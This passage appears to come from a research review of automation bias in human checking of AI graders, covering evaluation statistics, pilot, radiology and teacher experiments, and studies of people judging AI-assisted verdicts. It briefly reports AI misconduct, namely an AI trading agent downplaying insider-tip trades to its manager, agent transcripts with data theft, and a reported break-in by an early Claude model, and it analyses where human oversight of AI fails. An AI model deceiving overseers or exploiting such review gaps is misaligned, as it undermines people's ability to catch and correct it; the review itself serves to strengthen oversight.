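The saving depends on R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the AI's grades can predict. Suppose a study without AI would need n* human reviews, and that the AI grades N items. For a simple average, Kim's variance formula implies that the team needs

n = (1 − R²) / (1/n* − R²/N)

human reviews for the same precision. With n* = 200, N = 2,000 and an R² of 0.70, the answer is 65. More AI grades help less and less, and no number of them can bring the requirement below 60.

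Kim also shows that directing people to the items where the AI is least reliable reduces the number of human reviews needed. In one example, the AI grades 500 items of a type where R² is 0.8 and 500 of a type where it is 0.3. The most efficient design needs 94 human reviews, 61 of them on the second type. A design that puts 150 reviews on the first type needs 195 in total for the same precision.

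An R² of 0.70 is hard to reach when violations are rare. The grader in the worked example is right on 97% of transcripts, but three quarters of its flags are false, and its R² against the true labels is about 0.20. By Kim's formula, having it grade all 10,000 transcripts would reduce the number of human reviews needed from 200 to about 160.

Tests with real models gave similar results. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice exam questions, which gave 56 pairings. The judge would have reduced the number of human labels needed in only six of them, compared with having people check a random sample of answers directly. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it judged GPT-5.5's answers, but measuring its error rates well enough would have taken about four times as many human labels as the direct check. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven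 judges beat a human-only evaluation on Chatbot Arena, a collection of votes on chatbot answers, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

The two families also differ in what kind of human-labelled set they can use. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would contain only about ten violations, too few to measure sensitivity well, so a team may build a set with many more. Lee and colleagues show that their formula still works on such a set, while the simple gap method becomes biased. But their formula requires the grader to have the same sensitivity and specificity on the labelled set as on the new transcripts, which may not hold if a new model hides its mistakes in unfamiliar ways.

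### What happens if the labellers copied the AI

All of these methods treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues state this assumption, and Kim lists it as a limitation, noting that the method does not handle unreliable raters. Automation bias is a particular problem for this assumption because it leads reviewers to repeat the AI's errors, which their labels are supposed to reveal.

If the labellers in the worked example see the grader's verdicts and copy every one, the grader's measured sensitivity and specificity are both 100%, and the gap between human and AI labels is zero. Both methods then return the raw figure of 3.87%, and collecting more copied labels would make the team more confident in that figure without correcting it.

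In that case the model looks worse than it is. It looks better than it is if labellers check flags carefully but accept clearances with little checking, which seems more likely when they expect clearances to be correct. They reject the 297 false flags and confirm the 90 real ones, but miss the same ten violations as the grader. The grader's measured sensitivity is then 100%, and the corrected violation rate is 0.9% instead of 1%. The difference is small only because this grader catches most violations. If it had caught 50 of the 100, the same labellers would still have measured its sensitivity as 100%, and the team would have reported half the true violation rate.

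*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers tagged excerpts from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy, some unaided and some after seeing GPT-4's suggestions. A tag counted if at least three of five workers chose it. The researchers then used the workers' tags to score GPT-4's own tagging with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how many of the right tags a system finds with how many of its tags are right. The same GPT-4 tags scored 0.47 against tags from unaided workers and 0.79 against tags from workers who had seen the suggestions.

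Using five workers per excerpt did not prevent this, since all five had seen the same suggestions. The workers did not seem careless either. They were no faster with suggestions than without them, and they failed simple comprehension checks about as often in both cases.

The size of the effect may be different in safety review, because the tagging was subjective, the workers were not specialists, and some suggestions may have been better than what people would have chosen alone. But even if the suggestions improved the tags, those tags would be a poor test of GPT-4 if GPT-4 had helped write them.

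Ordinary human error is easier to correct for. Choi and colleagues show that a team can do this if it knows the labellers' error rates, which it can estimate from cases that experts have settled. However, this requires human and AI errors to be independent once the true answer is fixed. Among real violations, for example, the labeller must be no more likely to miss those that the AI grader missed. This condition fails if labellers copy the grader or share its blind spots. If nobody knows how reliable the labellers are, one label per item is generally not enough to determine the true rate.

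Some researchers keep the labels they use for validation separate from the AI's verdicts. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) has three annotators label every pair of texts without seeing one another's labels. It explains that a model should not set the reference labels because a judge that makes the same mistakes as that model would appear to perform well on the cases both get wrong. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues used an AI judge to score political bias in answers to 5,600 pairs of prompts. Two people independently assessed 50 of the response pairs without seeing the judge's scores. Their labels can reveal errors that labels copied from the judge would hide, but 50 pairs is a small sample. A kind of error that affected 6% of pairs would have about a 5% chance of not appearing in a random sample of that size.

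## What did studies of pilots, clinicians and teachers find?

Researchers can directly measure how often people correct a machine's errors by planting the errors themselves. They have done this since the 1990s with pilots and students at flight displays, and more recently with clinicians and teachers. None of these people were reviewing AI safety findings, but they faced a similar choice between a machine's output and evidence that contradicted it.

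### Pilots and flight displays

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reported on professional pilots who flew simulated routes in a cockpit with electronic displays. The flights contained planted opportunities for errors of omission and commission. In the best-known event from the group's pilot trials, the alerting system announced an engine fire that did not exist. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Safety reviewers who can describe careful checking may also fail to do it.

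In a study by other researchers, 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment.

In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment with 80 undergraduates that measured the two kinds of error separately. Students with the aid made far more errors of omission than students without it. To test for errors of commission, the researchers had the aid give six directives that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.9 of the six, or 65%, even though they knew the gauges were always right. Only one student followed none of the directives, while 23% followed all six.

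That 65% can't be compared with an unaided rate, because a student without an aid has no directive to follow. Safety review differs because someone reading a transcript alone can also wrongly conclude that a model hid a mistake. It is also not settled which error is more common. A 2012 review of clinical decision support by Goddard and colleagues cites two aviation studies with more commission errors than omission errors, and another with an omission rate of 55% and no commission errors.

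### Why people follow a machine they know can fail

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attributes both complacency and automation bias to where people direct their attention. People with several things to do tend to neglect the task that a machine seems to be handling. If that task is monitoring, they check the gauges too rarely to notice a failure, which looks like complacency. If it is a decision, they act on the machine's recommendation before weighing the contrary evidence, which looks like bias. They may never look at that evidence, look at it without taking it in, or take it in and discount it. The invented reviewer who read only the two messages the grader cited never looked at message 9, where the assistant admitted deleting the invoice. When the same reviewer skimmed the payment-record transcript, they may have looked at the crucial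 message without taking it in.

Skitka's results fit this account only partly. The students' most demanding task was to keep a moving target centred with a joystick. If the aid had freed attention for that task, students with the aid should have done it better, but there was no significant difference. They didn't report less effort either. They evidently attended less to the gauges, but the experiment does not show what they attended to instead.

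Checking also takes effort, which seems wasted when the machine usually turns out to be right. Skitka tested what happens when checking takes almost no effort. In a written scenario, 70 students had to shut down one of two aircraft engines. The computer indicated a problem with one engine and the gauges indicated a problem with the other. The scenario included the reliability of each source. Over 18 choices, the average was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer). Most students chose the more reliable source, though some leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges. Skitka concluded that commission errors happen mainly because people fail to look at other evidence, not because they see it and discount it.

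Answering a questionnaire that states each source's reliability is much easier than making a real decision, so the conclusion may not hold in a busy cockpit. If it does, the problem should be worse in safety review, because reading a thirty-turn transcript takes perhaps ten minutes and glancing at a gauge takes a second. But a harder task does not always lead to more bias. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) found both kinds of error among people prescribing drugs with computerised decision support, but no effect of task complexity.

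Another explanation is that people believe the machine is more accurate than they are. In Skitka's monitoring experiment, students who thought that following the aid made them more accurate made more errors of both kinds. Yet the students as a group underrated the aid, estimating that its directives were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Overconfidence in its general reliability therefore can't explain why they followed it so often, though they may still have assumed it was right in the particular case.

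Finally, people may feel that the machine shares the responsibility. People tend to make less effort in a group than alone, and Skitka suggested, according to Aviation Today, that they treat a computer like another member of the team. Students who felt that they could hand responsibility to the aid made more errors. This feeling and the belief that the aid improved accuracy both correlated with the two error rates, with correlations from 0.44 to 0.66. But the students answered these questions after the session, so some may have been explaining what they had already done. Mosier and colleagues found that the pilots who felt accountable for their performance double-checked more.

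If shared responsibility is part of the problem, adding a second person might not help. Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, and the pairs made no fewer errors. The second student in each pair, acting as co-pilot, also had multiplication problems to solve, but most second reviewers on a safety team have other work too. The same experiment tried three kinds of training. Students who had learned about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, followed an average of 2.6 of six wrong directives, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify every directive had no significant effect on its own, nor did showing the word "Verify" beside each one, and none of these measures reduced omission errors.

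### Does expertise protect?

Safety teams might expect their specialists to do better than students using a joystick, who have little experience. The best tests of this are in radiology, because researchers can show the same images to people of different seniority.

Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

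| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* makes clear that the figures of around 80% are for readers who had correct advice, not for readers working alone. The falls from that level therefore combine the loss of good advice with the harm done by bad advice. The right-hand column shows the share of errors that readers corrected, which was less than half even for the most experienced.

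In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists each checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall), once with AI software and once without, at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, the software had marked at least one normal feature as an aneurysm. The three least experienced readers rated those spots as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only seven with it. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times with the software, compared with nine times without it. The three board-certified radiologists gave 18 "certainly normal" ratings without the software and 14 with it, which was not a significant change. The three specialist neuroradiologists gave 19 both times.

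With three people at each level, one unusual reader could account for much of the difference. The least experienced readers also gained the most from the software, finding 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. A team that looked only at false alarms would conclude that junior readers should work without AI, and those readers would then miss more aneurysms.

Other clinical studies mostly show the same pattern. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% for students and 4.3% for qualified radiographers. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* used an index on which values above 1 mean the AI misled people towards a wrong diagnosis of ear infection. The index was 1.4 for medical students and fell steadily with experience, to 0.9 for clinicians with at least 11 years' experience.

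But experts can go wrong by rejecting good advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found that experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first diagnosis even though the AI's suggestion was also correct. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, so the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated their own information and the AI's as statistically independent, which is the same mistake as counting an AI verdict and a human's signature beside it as two separate pieces of evidence.

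Expertise in these studies mostly means years of making the same judgement, often without AI. A safety reviewer may have worked in machine learning for a decade but read very few transcripts without a score attached. By that measure, some senior reviewers are closer to the residents than to the neuroradiologists. Even long practice does not remove automation bias. In a simulation described in the 2010 review, experienced air traffic controllers used an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the aid failed, considerably fewer of them spotted a conflict than when they had worked without it.

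### Drivers, airline pilots and air defence crews

Accidents isolate causes less well than experiments do, but the people involved had strong reasons to pay attention. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines cases from driving, aviation and air defence.

In the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In the weeks before the crash, Tesla's president at the time tested the system and wrote that he got so comfortable with it that he drove past exits while absorbed in emails and calls. He added that this was not a recommended use, so, like the pilots with the false fire warning, he knew the rule.

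The aviation cases are less clear examples of automation bias. Airbus aircraft prevent pilots from exceeding certain limits, while Boeing aircraft warn them but let them override the warning. Both designs have good safety records but have also failed. Boeing did not properly explain new stabilising software on the 737 Max to pilots, and crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. On Air France Flight 447, an Airbus, ice disrupted the speed readings and the autopilot shut off. The crew then stalled the plane and did not recognise the stall, although a stall warning was sounding among many other alerts. The 737 Max pilots lacked the knowledge to supervise the automation, and the Flight 447 crew had too many alerts to pick out the one that mattered. Reviewers of AI findings could face either problem even if they don't trust the AI too much.

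The US Army's Patriot missile system is the closest parallel to sign-off. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed three people in total. The Army preferred to run the system in automatic mode, and critics said that its training favoured rote drills over judgement. In some of the incidents, however, the system was in a semi-automatic mode, and a person approved an attack on a target that the system had misidentified, so the approval step added no protection.

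The opposite policy has risks too. The Navy trains crews on its similar Aegis system to make decisions themselves and to expect some equipment to fail. In 1988, Aegis correctly showed that an aircraft near the USS Vincennes was civilian and climbing. The crew, who were already fighting Iranian ships, reported a descending military aircraft and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues conclude that either policy can lead to disaster, especially under stress. Safety teams therefore have reason not to treat every disagreement with an AI grader as a sign of good judgement.

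### Teachers and wrong grades

The most direct test of whether people are more lenient towards an AI's mistake than a colleague's is a preregistered experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece, reported in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026). Each teacher saw a piece of student work in their own subject, a checklist showing which parts were right, and a suggested score of five out of ten. The score was always wrong, because some teachers saw work that deserved an eight and the others saw work that deserved a two. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the score came from either an AI system or a human colleague.

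The task was easy by design. The news site Silicon Canals describes an example in which the checklist marks four of five parts correct, so anyone who counts the ticks can see that the work is worth eight. Teachers then gave their own grades, and the researchers measured how far each was from the correct one.

When the score was too harsh, teachers' grades were on average 22% further below the correct grade if they thought an AI, rather than a colleague, had given the score. For example, if teachers who saw a colleague's harsh score graded one point too low on average, those who saw an AI's would grade about 1.2 points too low. When the score was too lenient, the label made no measurable difference. Every teacher saw a wrong score, so the experiment measures only what the AI label adds to any anchoring effect a colleague's score would also have.

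*Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) reports that teachers rated AI as less fair, less competent and less accountable than a human colleague. Most did not want to use it, so liking AI does not explain why they deferred to it. But a harsh score seems to have made this AI grader look rigorous. Teachers who saw one gave the AI higher ratings for ability and responsibility, and in the researchers' analysis these ratings explained over half of the label's effect. Teachers who saw a lenient AI score thought less of the AI and overrode it. The researchers randomised the label, not these opinions, so the opinions could partly be justifications for a grade that a teacher had already decided to accept.

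The effect was strongest among younger, more educated and more technically confident teachers. This is a concern for safety teams, whose members often fit the same description. The result also complicates Skitka's conclusion that people go wrong mainly because they don't look at the evidence, since the checklist was on the same screen as the score. Some teachers may not have counted the ticks, but others probably did and still only partly corrected the score.

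### Would the same happen with flags and clearances?

An overly harsh grade resembles a false flag, and an overly lenient one resembles a wrong clearance. If this comparison holds, reviewers would be slower to correct a false flag from an AI than one from a colleague, but would correct a wrong clearance equally well from either.

The prediction about flags is plausible, and other motives could make it more likely to hold. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up a positive AI finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it. A safety reviewer who dismisses a flag could also be blamed if the flag proves right. Accepting a false flag wastes time and makes a model look worse than it is, but it rarely lets a dangerous model through.

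The evidence for the prediction about clearances is much weaker. The lenient scores show only that teachers treated the AI and the colleague alike, and they could have corrected both poorly. Teachers also had the answer in front of them, while a reviewer has to find the one message in a long transcript that contradicts the grader. A clearance usually looks normal, unlike a generous grade for poor work. In the worked example with 10,000 transcripts, nearly all the clearances were correct.

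Clinical evidence also suggests that an AI's clearances are more dangerous than its alarms. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine labels a case normal. Many readers in the study by Kim and colleagues assumed that the makers had tuned the software to miss very little, and they worried little about overlooked aneurysms. The only errors planted in the study were false alarms, so it could not test whether this confidence was justified.

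Both results could be true. When the evidence is on screen, the machine's influence depends on how credible it seems, and a harsh verdict may seem more credible. A clearance gives people little reason to look for evidence, which matters when they have to find it themselves. If this explanation is right, the teacher experiment is a better guide to how reviewers judge a flagged passage than to how they check many clearances.

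Experience with the machine's errors could also change how people treat its flags and its clearances. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, distinguish compliance (acting when an aid raises an alarm) from reliance (not acting when it stays silent). They note earlier findings that misses and false alarms affect the two unequally. A reviewer soon learns about false flags by opening them and finding nothing wrong. Misses stay hidden unless someone reads the clearances, so the reviewer has much less chance to learn to distrust clearances.

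### No alarm, and a written explanation

A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine may discover the mistake within minutes, and a follow-up scan can show a radiologist that there was no aneurysm. Safety reviewers usually do not get this feedback. Anthropic's staff did not find the January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 until August. A reviewer who signs a wrong clearance may never learn of the error, so every sign-off can seem like a success, which makes complacency more likely.

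The advice in these studies also took a different form from an AI grader's. Skitka's aid gave short directives, the radiologists saw marks or categories, and the teachers saw a number. An AI grader writes an argument that both interprets and judges the evidence, so a reviewer may take the interpretation as well as the verdict from it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a large language model showed significant automation bias when its advice was wrong, so the older findings probably extend to written advice. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent writing makes the bias stronger, but found no study that had tested this directly.

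## What happens when people check AI judgements of AI output?

Four recent studies come closer to safety review than the experiments with pilots, radiologists and teachers. In each, people made a judgement with an AI system's written opinion in front of them, and in most cases they were judging AI output. None of the studies recruited professional safety reviewers.

### Fewer corrections with AI help

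Shi and colleagues used more questions than any of the other three studies. They recruited 416 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and gave them 3,957 questions from eight datasets. In about 1,200 of the questions, which resemble a safety reviewer's work, participants judged whether an AI assistant's last message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, or whether a long transcript showed an AI agent behaving suspiciously. The rest covered cultural facts, web research, reasoning puzzles, bias, and which of two AI replies a user preferred.

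Three people answered each question without help, and three answered it with each of two kinds of AI help, for a total of 35,613 judgements. Each group's most common answer counted as the human verdict. For the first kind of help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three possible answers with a short reason for each. The screen showed these in random order and hid the model's confidence, so that people would not simply pick its top answer. For the second, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones, answered those where its confidence was high and left the rest to the person.

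With Sonnet's list, the correction rate (the share of questions the AI got wrong that people got right) fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. With Gemini's smaller questions, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On questions the AI got right, human accuracy rose by 7.3 and 11.5 percentage points, respectively.

Sonnet was wrong on about 1,370 questions. People without help corrected about 500 of those errors, while people with the list corrected about 280. But people with the list also got about 190 more of the other questions right, so overall human accuracy fell only slightly, from 62.5% to 61.7%. With Gemini's help, accuracy rose to 64.5%, even though people made about 210 fewer corrections. A team that tracked only accuracy would have concluded that Gemini's help was working.

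On the household-robot tasks, people with AI help wrongly approved more dangerous plans but wrongly refused fewer harmless ones. On detailed plans that were unsafe, people without help answered correctly 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% for people with Sonnet's list and 84.9% for people with Gemini's questions. On tasks that spelled out the objects and actions, unaided people refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that they accepted.

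The experiment with Greek teachers left open how readily people accept an AI's wrong clearance. The robot tasks suggest that people accept some they would otherwise have rejected, but the comparison is weak. Shi and colleagues caution that all their comparisons between conditions are observational. They ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. Only 11 people judged the robot tasks without help, at about 175 tasks each, while the groups with help had 21 and 43 people. A few unusually careful people in the small group could explain part of the difference.

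This kind of comparison can easily be biased, and Shi and colleagues corrected two early problems with their data before calculating their results. On one dataset, the unaided group had about seven answers per question and the other groups about three, which favoured the unaided group because larger groups vote more accurately. On another, the software discarded a quarter of the unaided answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format, but it discarded almost none of the answers from people who had Gemini's help.

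Some of the AI's "errors" may also have been errors in the answer key. One agent transcript contained the data theft that the AI described, but the key seems to have recorded whether the agent's hidden task succeeded, not whether the agent behaved suspiciously. As a result, people with help appeared to rely too much on the AI's verdict of "suspicious". Cases like this make the fall in corrections look larger than it was.

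AI help may even have improved judgements of these long agent transcripts, which resemble an auditing agent's output more closely than anything else in the study. Accuracy was about 61% without help, 66% with Sonnet's list and 72% with Gemini's questions. There were only 106 transcripts, so each figure has a margin of error of almost ten points.

An earlier study by several of the same researchers, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found gains without a matching loss. It showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions on which the model had little confidence, and human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions where the AI was right and by 5.3 points, which was not a significant change, where it was wrong. This result does not contradict the later one, because people who got only 28.4%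 of questions right were correcting few of the AI's errors to begin with, and the test set contained just 122 questions. Xu and colleagues also found that splitting questions into parts did not improve the detection of deception. They suspect that the parts dealt with the topic of a conversation rather than whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

### Which part of the AI's output misleads people

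In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, an AI trading agent buys shares after receiving an insider's tips. In its report to its manager, it mentions the tips but says it did not act on them directly. The answer key labels this not deceptive. All three people who judged it without help agreed, but all three who had Sonnet's list answered that it was deceptive, and they were less confident on average than the first group. "They doubted and deferred anyway," the researchers write. Sonnet's answer is arguably defensible, but people who defer despite their doubts can't serve as a second check.

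When the AI's preferred answer was wrong, seeing a list of alternatives rarely led people to the right one. Shi and colleagues looked at cases where Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on its list was right. Among people who picked an answer from the list, only 11% picked the right one on the deception questions, and 16% on the questions about preferred replies. Both sets of questions have two possible answers, so guessing at random would have done better. People could not see which answer Sonnet preferred, so they presumably found its reasons for the wrong answer more convincing. But people without help also often got these questions wrong.

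Gemini's smaller questions left people even less to do. On the cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts itself and left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions. In another example, people had to choose between two replies to a worried user, and Gemini had already answered the part "Which option is better overall?". All three people with Gemini's help chose the reply it favoured, while all three without help chose the other, which was correct according to the answer key.

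Both kinds of help showed people answers and reasons together. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) separated the two. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, asked Prolific workers to fact-check single sentences written by Google's chatbot in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained fact-checkers had already labelled all 1,918 sentences as accurate or inaccurate.

The AI fact-checker in this study, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, copies out relevant quotes, reasons about each claim, and then gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs. They took the most common verdict and used the share of the remaining runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of sentences.

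In the first wave, 475 people without help were right 75.1% of the time. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and a majority vote of the human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using human votes for these sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so accuracy would probably be slightly lower on new ones.

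The second wave tested what to show people when they judge such low-confidence sentences. One group of raters worked without help and nine other groups each saw a different selection of the AI's output, with about 72 people per group. Three of the groups show the pattern:

| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% |
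| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is an estimate based on the group's overall accuracy of 69.8%. People who saw the AI's full analysis did best when the AI was right and far worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Adding the AI's confidence to the full analysis gave a similar result. Showing only the AI's verdict and confidence also reduced accuracy when the AI was wrong, but by less.

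Showing raters only the quoted evidence improved their accuracy where the AI was right and did no measurable harm where it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotes may still have been useful when the verdict was wrong. For example, if the AI finds the right web page but misreads a date on it, a rater who sees only the quote can still read the date correctly. If the rater also sees the AI's reasoning, they encounter the misreading first, as part of an argument. The AI's conclusions were also unusually likely to mislead because the study used the sentences on which the AI was least sure, and it was wrong on about 40% of them.

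The harm from showing the full analysis is better supported than the benefit of showing evidence alone. Such harm would appear by chance less than 0.1% of the time. The overall gain from evidence, from 67.3% to 73.3%, would appear by chance 2.3% of the time, which is weak support because the researchers compared nine kinds of help with the same unaided group. Raters who saw only a verdict, with no reasoning or confidence, did slightly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong, but the difference narrowly missed significance, so it is unclear whether a bare verdict is harmless.

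Two other groups were neither helped nor harmed. One saw search results without selected quotes, and the other saw two full analyses, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one arguing that it was not. The second group had about twice as much to read as any other, and its members may have ignored the material.

### Warnings, bonuses and practice

The instructions in the DeepMind study told participants that the AI was still learning and made mistakes. The box with the AI's output had a warning that it could be misleading, and each verdict had a note that it could be incorrect. People who saw the full analysis still followed it too often.

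Paying people for accuracy did not solve the problem either. Jain and colleagues repeated three of the conditions with a bonus that doubled the hourly pay of anyone who got at least 80% of their ratings right. Among people who worked unaided, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences the AI had misjudged from 61.4% to 67.1%, so they could do better when they tried harder. But among people offered the bonus, those who saw the full analysis still did much worse on these sentences than those who worked unaided. This suggests laziness is not the main explanation, at least for this task.

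In the next wave, the researchers showed evidence alone to a larger group of 264 people, so that each sentence had enough ratings for a vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 low-confidence sentences, and combining human votes with AI verdicts gave 91.3% accuracy on the full set. However, people from the earlier waves could take part again, while the unaided votes used for comparison came from the first wave. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may explain some of the improvement.

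The final wave tested this directly, with about 471 people in each of four conditions. They came from the same pool of workers, who by then had more experience of fact-checking. Unaided raters were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave, and on 74.1% of the 280 low-confidence sentences, up from 67.3% in the second wave.

Evidence alone no longer measurably helped these practised raters. The full analysis with a verdict and confidence figure had made little difference to overall accuracy before, but now it reduced accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The same analysis without the confidence figure had no significant effect.

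This makes sense if the AI's analysis pulls everyone's accuracy towards the AI's own. The AI was right on about 60% of these sentences, so people who are right on 74% unaided lose more by following it than people who are right on 67%. Practice may not fully explain the higher unaided scores, because weaker raters may have been more likely to drop out. Either way, the practised raters resemble professional reviewers more than the beginners do, and the most persuasive form of help reduced their accuracy the most.

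### When people's own research makes them surer of a wrong answer

The DeepMind raters could look things up as well as read the AI's output. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave people enough time to investigate for themselves and found that it did little to help them catch the AI's mistakes.

Researchers recruited 106 UK freelancers through the hiring site Upwork to answer 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants first stated how likely they thought each was. They then read an answer from a June 2023 version of GPT-4, knowing that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and stated their probabilities again. Next they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online,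 without using chatbots, and gave a final probability. Half of the participants also received a list of questions to investigate, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly (75%). Final accuracy averaged 74% for participants without the list and 73% for those with it. After roughly 16 hours of research each, participants were on average no more accurate than if they had copied every GPT-4 answer.

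People became more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones, so their research had some value. But both groups were also more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after the research than before it. If people start with the right amount of trust in an AI and weigh what they find correctly, their confidence in its wrong answers should fall on average. It could reasonably rise only if they started out trusting the AI too little.

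Some participants' explanations suggest that they trusted a wrong answer because they found nothing to contradict it. One who had become surer of a wrong answer wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Another had followed GPT-4's suggested questions and found that the results matched its answer. But in specialist fields, a beginner can easily search for 20 minutes without finding the rule or exception that matters, so finding no contradiction is weak evidence. For the 12 wrong answers, experts judged that on average only 39% of GPT-4's suggested questions would lead a beginner towards the truth.

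Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, because participants seem to have taken support for any part of the AI's answer as support for its conclusion. Automation bias probably played a part too, because the belief they went on to confirm came from the AI. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer before starting their research, so the experiment cannot show how many people would have reached the same wrong answers without it. It also included only 12 wrong answers, all in fields that few participants knew.

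A reviewer of AI safety findings could make the same mistake. If the grader gives a transcript a low score for concealment and the reviewer looks through it for ten minutes without finding a lie, they may sign off with more confidence than they had before. That extra confidence is justified only to the extent that they would have recognised a lie if there had been one.

### Good results without good checking

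An influential 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues seemed more encouraging. People who could chat with a language model answered hard questions better than people or the model did alone. Participants described questioning the model closely and asking it for specific facts, which sounds like effective supervision.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and suggest a simpler explanation for part of the result: some people may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers to the others. On questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the right answer and 5.6 when they got the wrong one. They did best when they sent none.

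Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and an AI gets 70 right, including 42 of the 60 that the person does not know. If the person answers the 40 themselves and copies the AI on the other 60, they score 82, which is 12 more than the AI, without catching a single mistake by examining its reasoning. But if a later AI gets 95 right, including all 40 that the person knows, the same method scores 95 and the person adds nothing.

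The evidence for this explanation is only a correlation. Harder questions could lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, even if people were checking the model carefully. The pattern did not appear in the experiment's other task, which asked about long stories that people had no time to read in full. Few people could have known those answers beforehand, so the pattern's absence fits the explanation but does not prove it.

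Recchia and colleagues also ran a preliminary experiment in which 192 Prolific workers answered questions that few of them could answer from their own knowledge. The workers chatted with an OpenAI model that was right 75% of the time on its own. Those who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model. Those who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model. In a longer version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report that reading both arguments improved accuracy when the model was wrong, but not enough to produce an overall advantage.

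### How accepted suggestions inflate the AI's score

These three studies had answer keys that did not depend on the participants. The tagging experiment by Schroeder and colleagues instead used the participants' own labels as the answer key, and GPT-4's F1 score against those labels rose from 0.47 to 0.79 once people had seen its suggestions.

The main test used 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York, with 20 possible tags. Without suggestions, a majority of the five people tagging each excerpt chose about 40% of the tags that GPT-4 had assigned. With suggestions, that share rose to 81–87%, depending on how the screen presented them. Labelling the suggestions as AI-generated made little difference.

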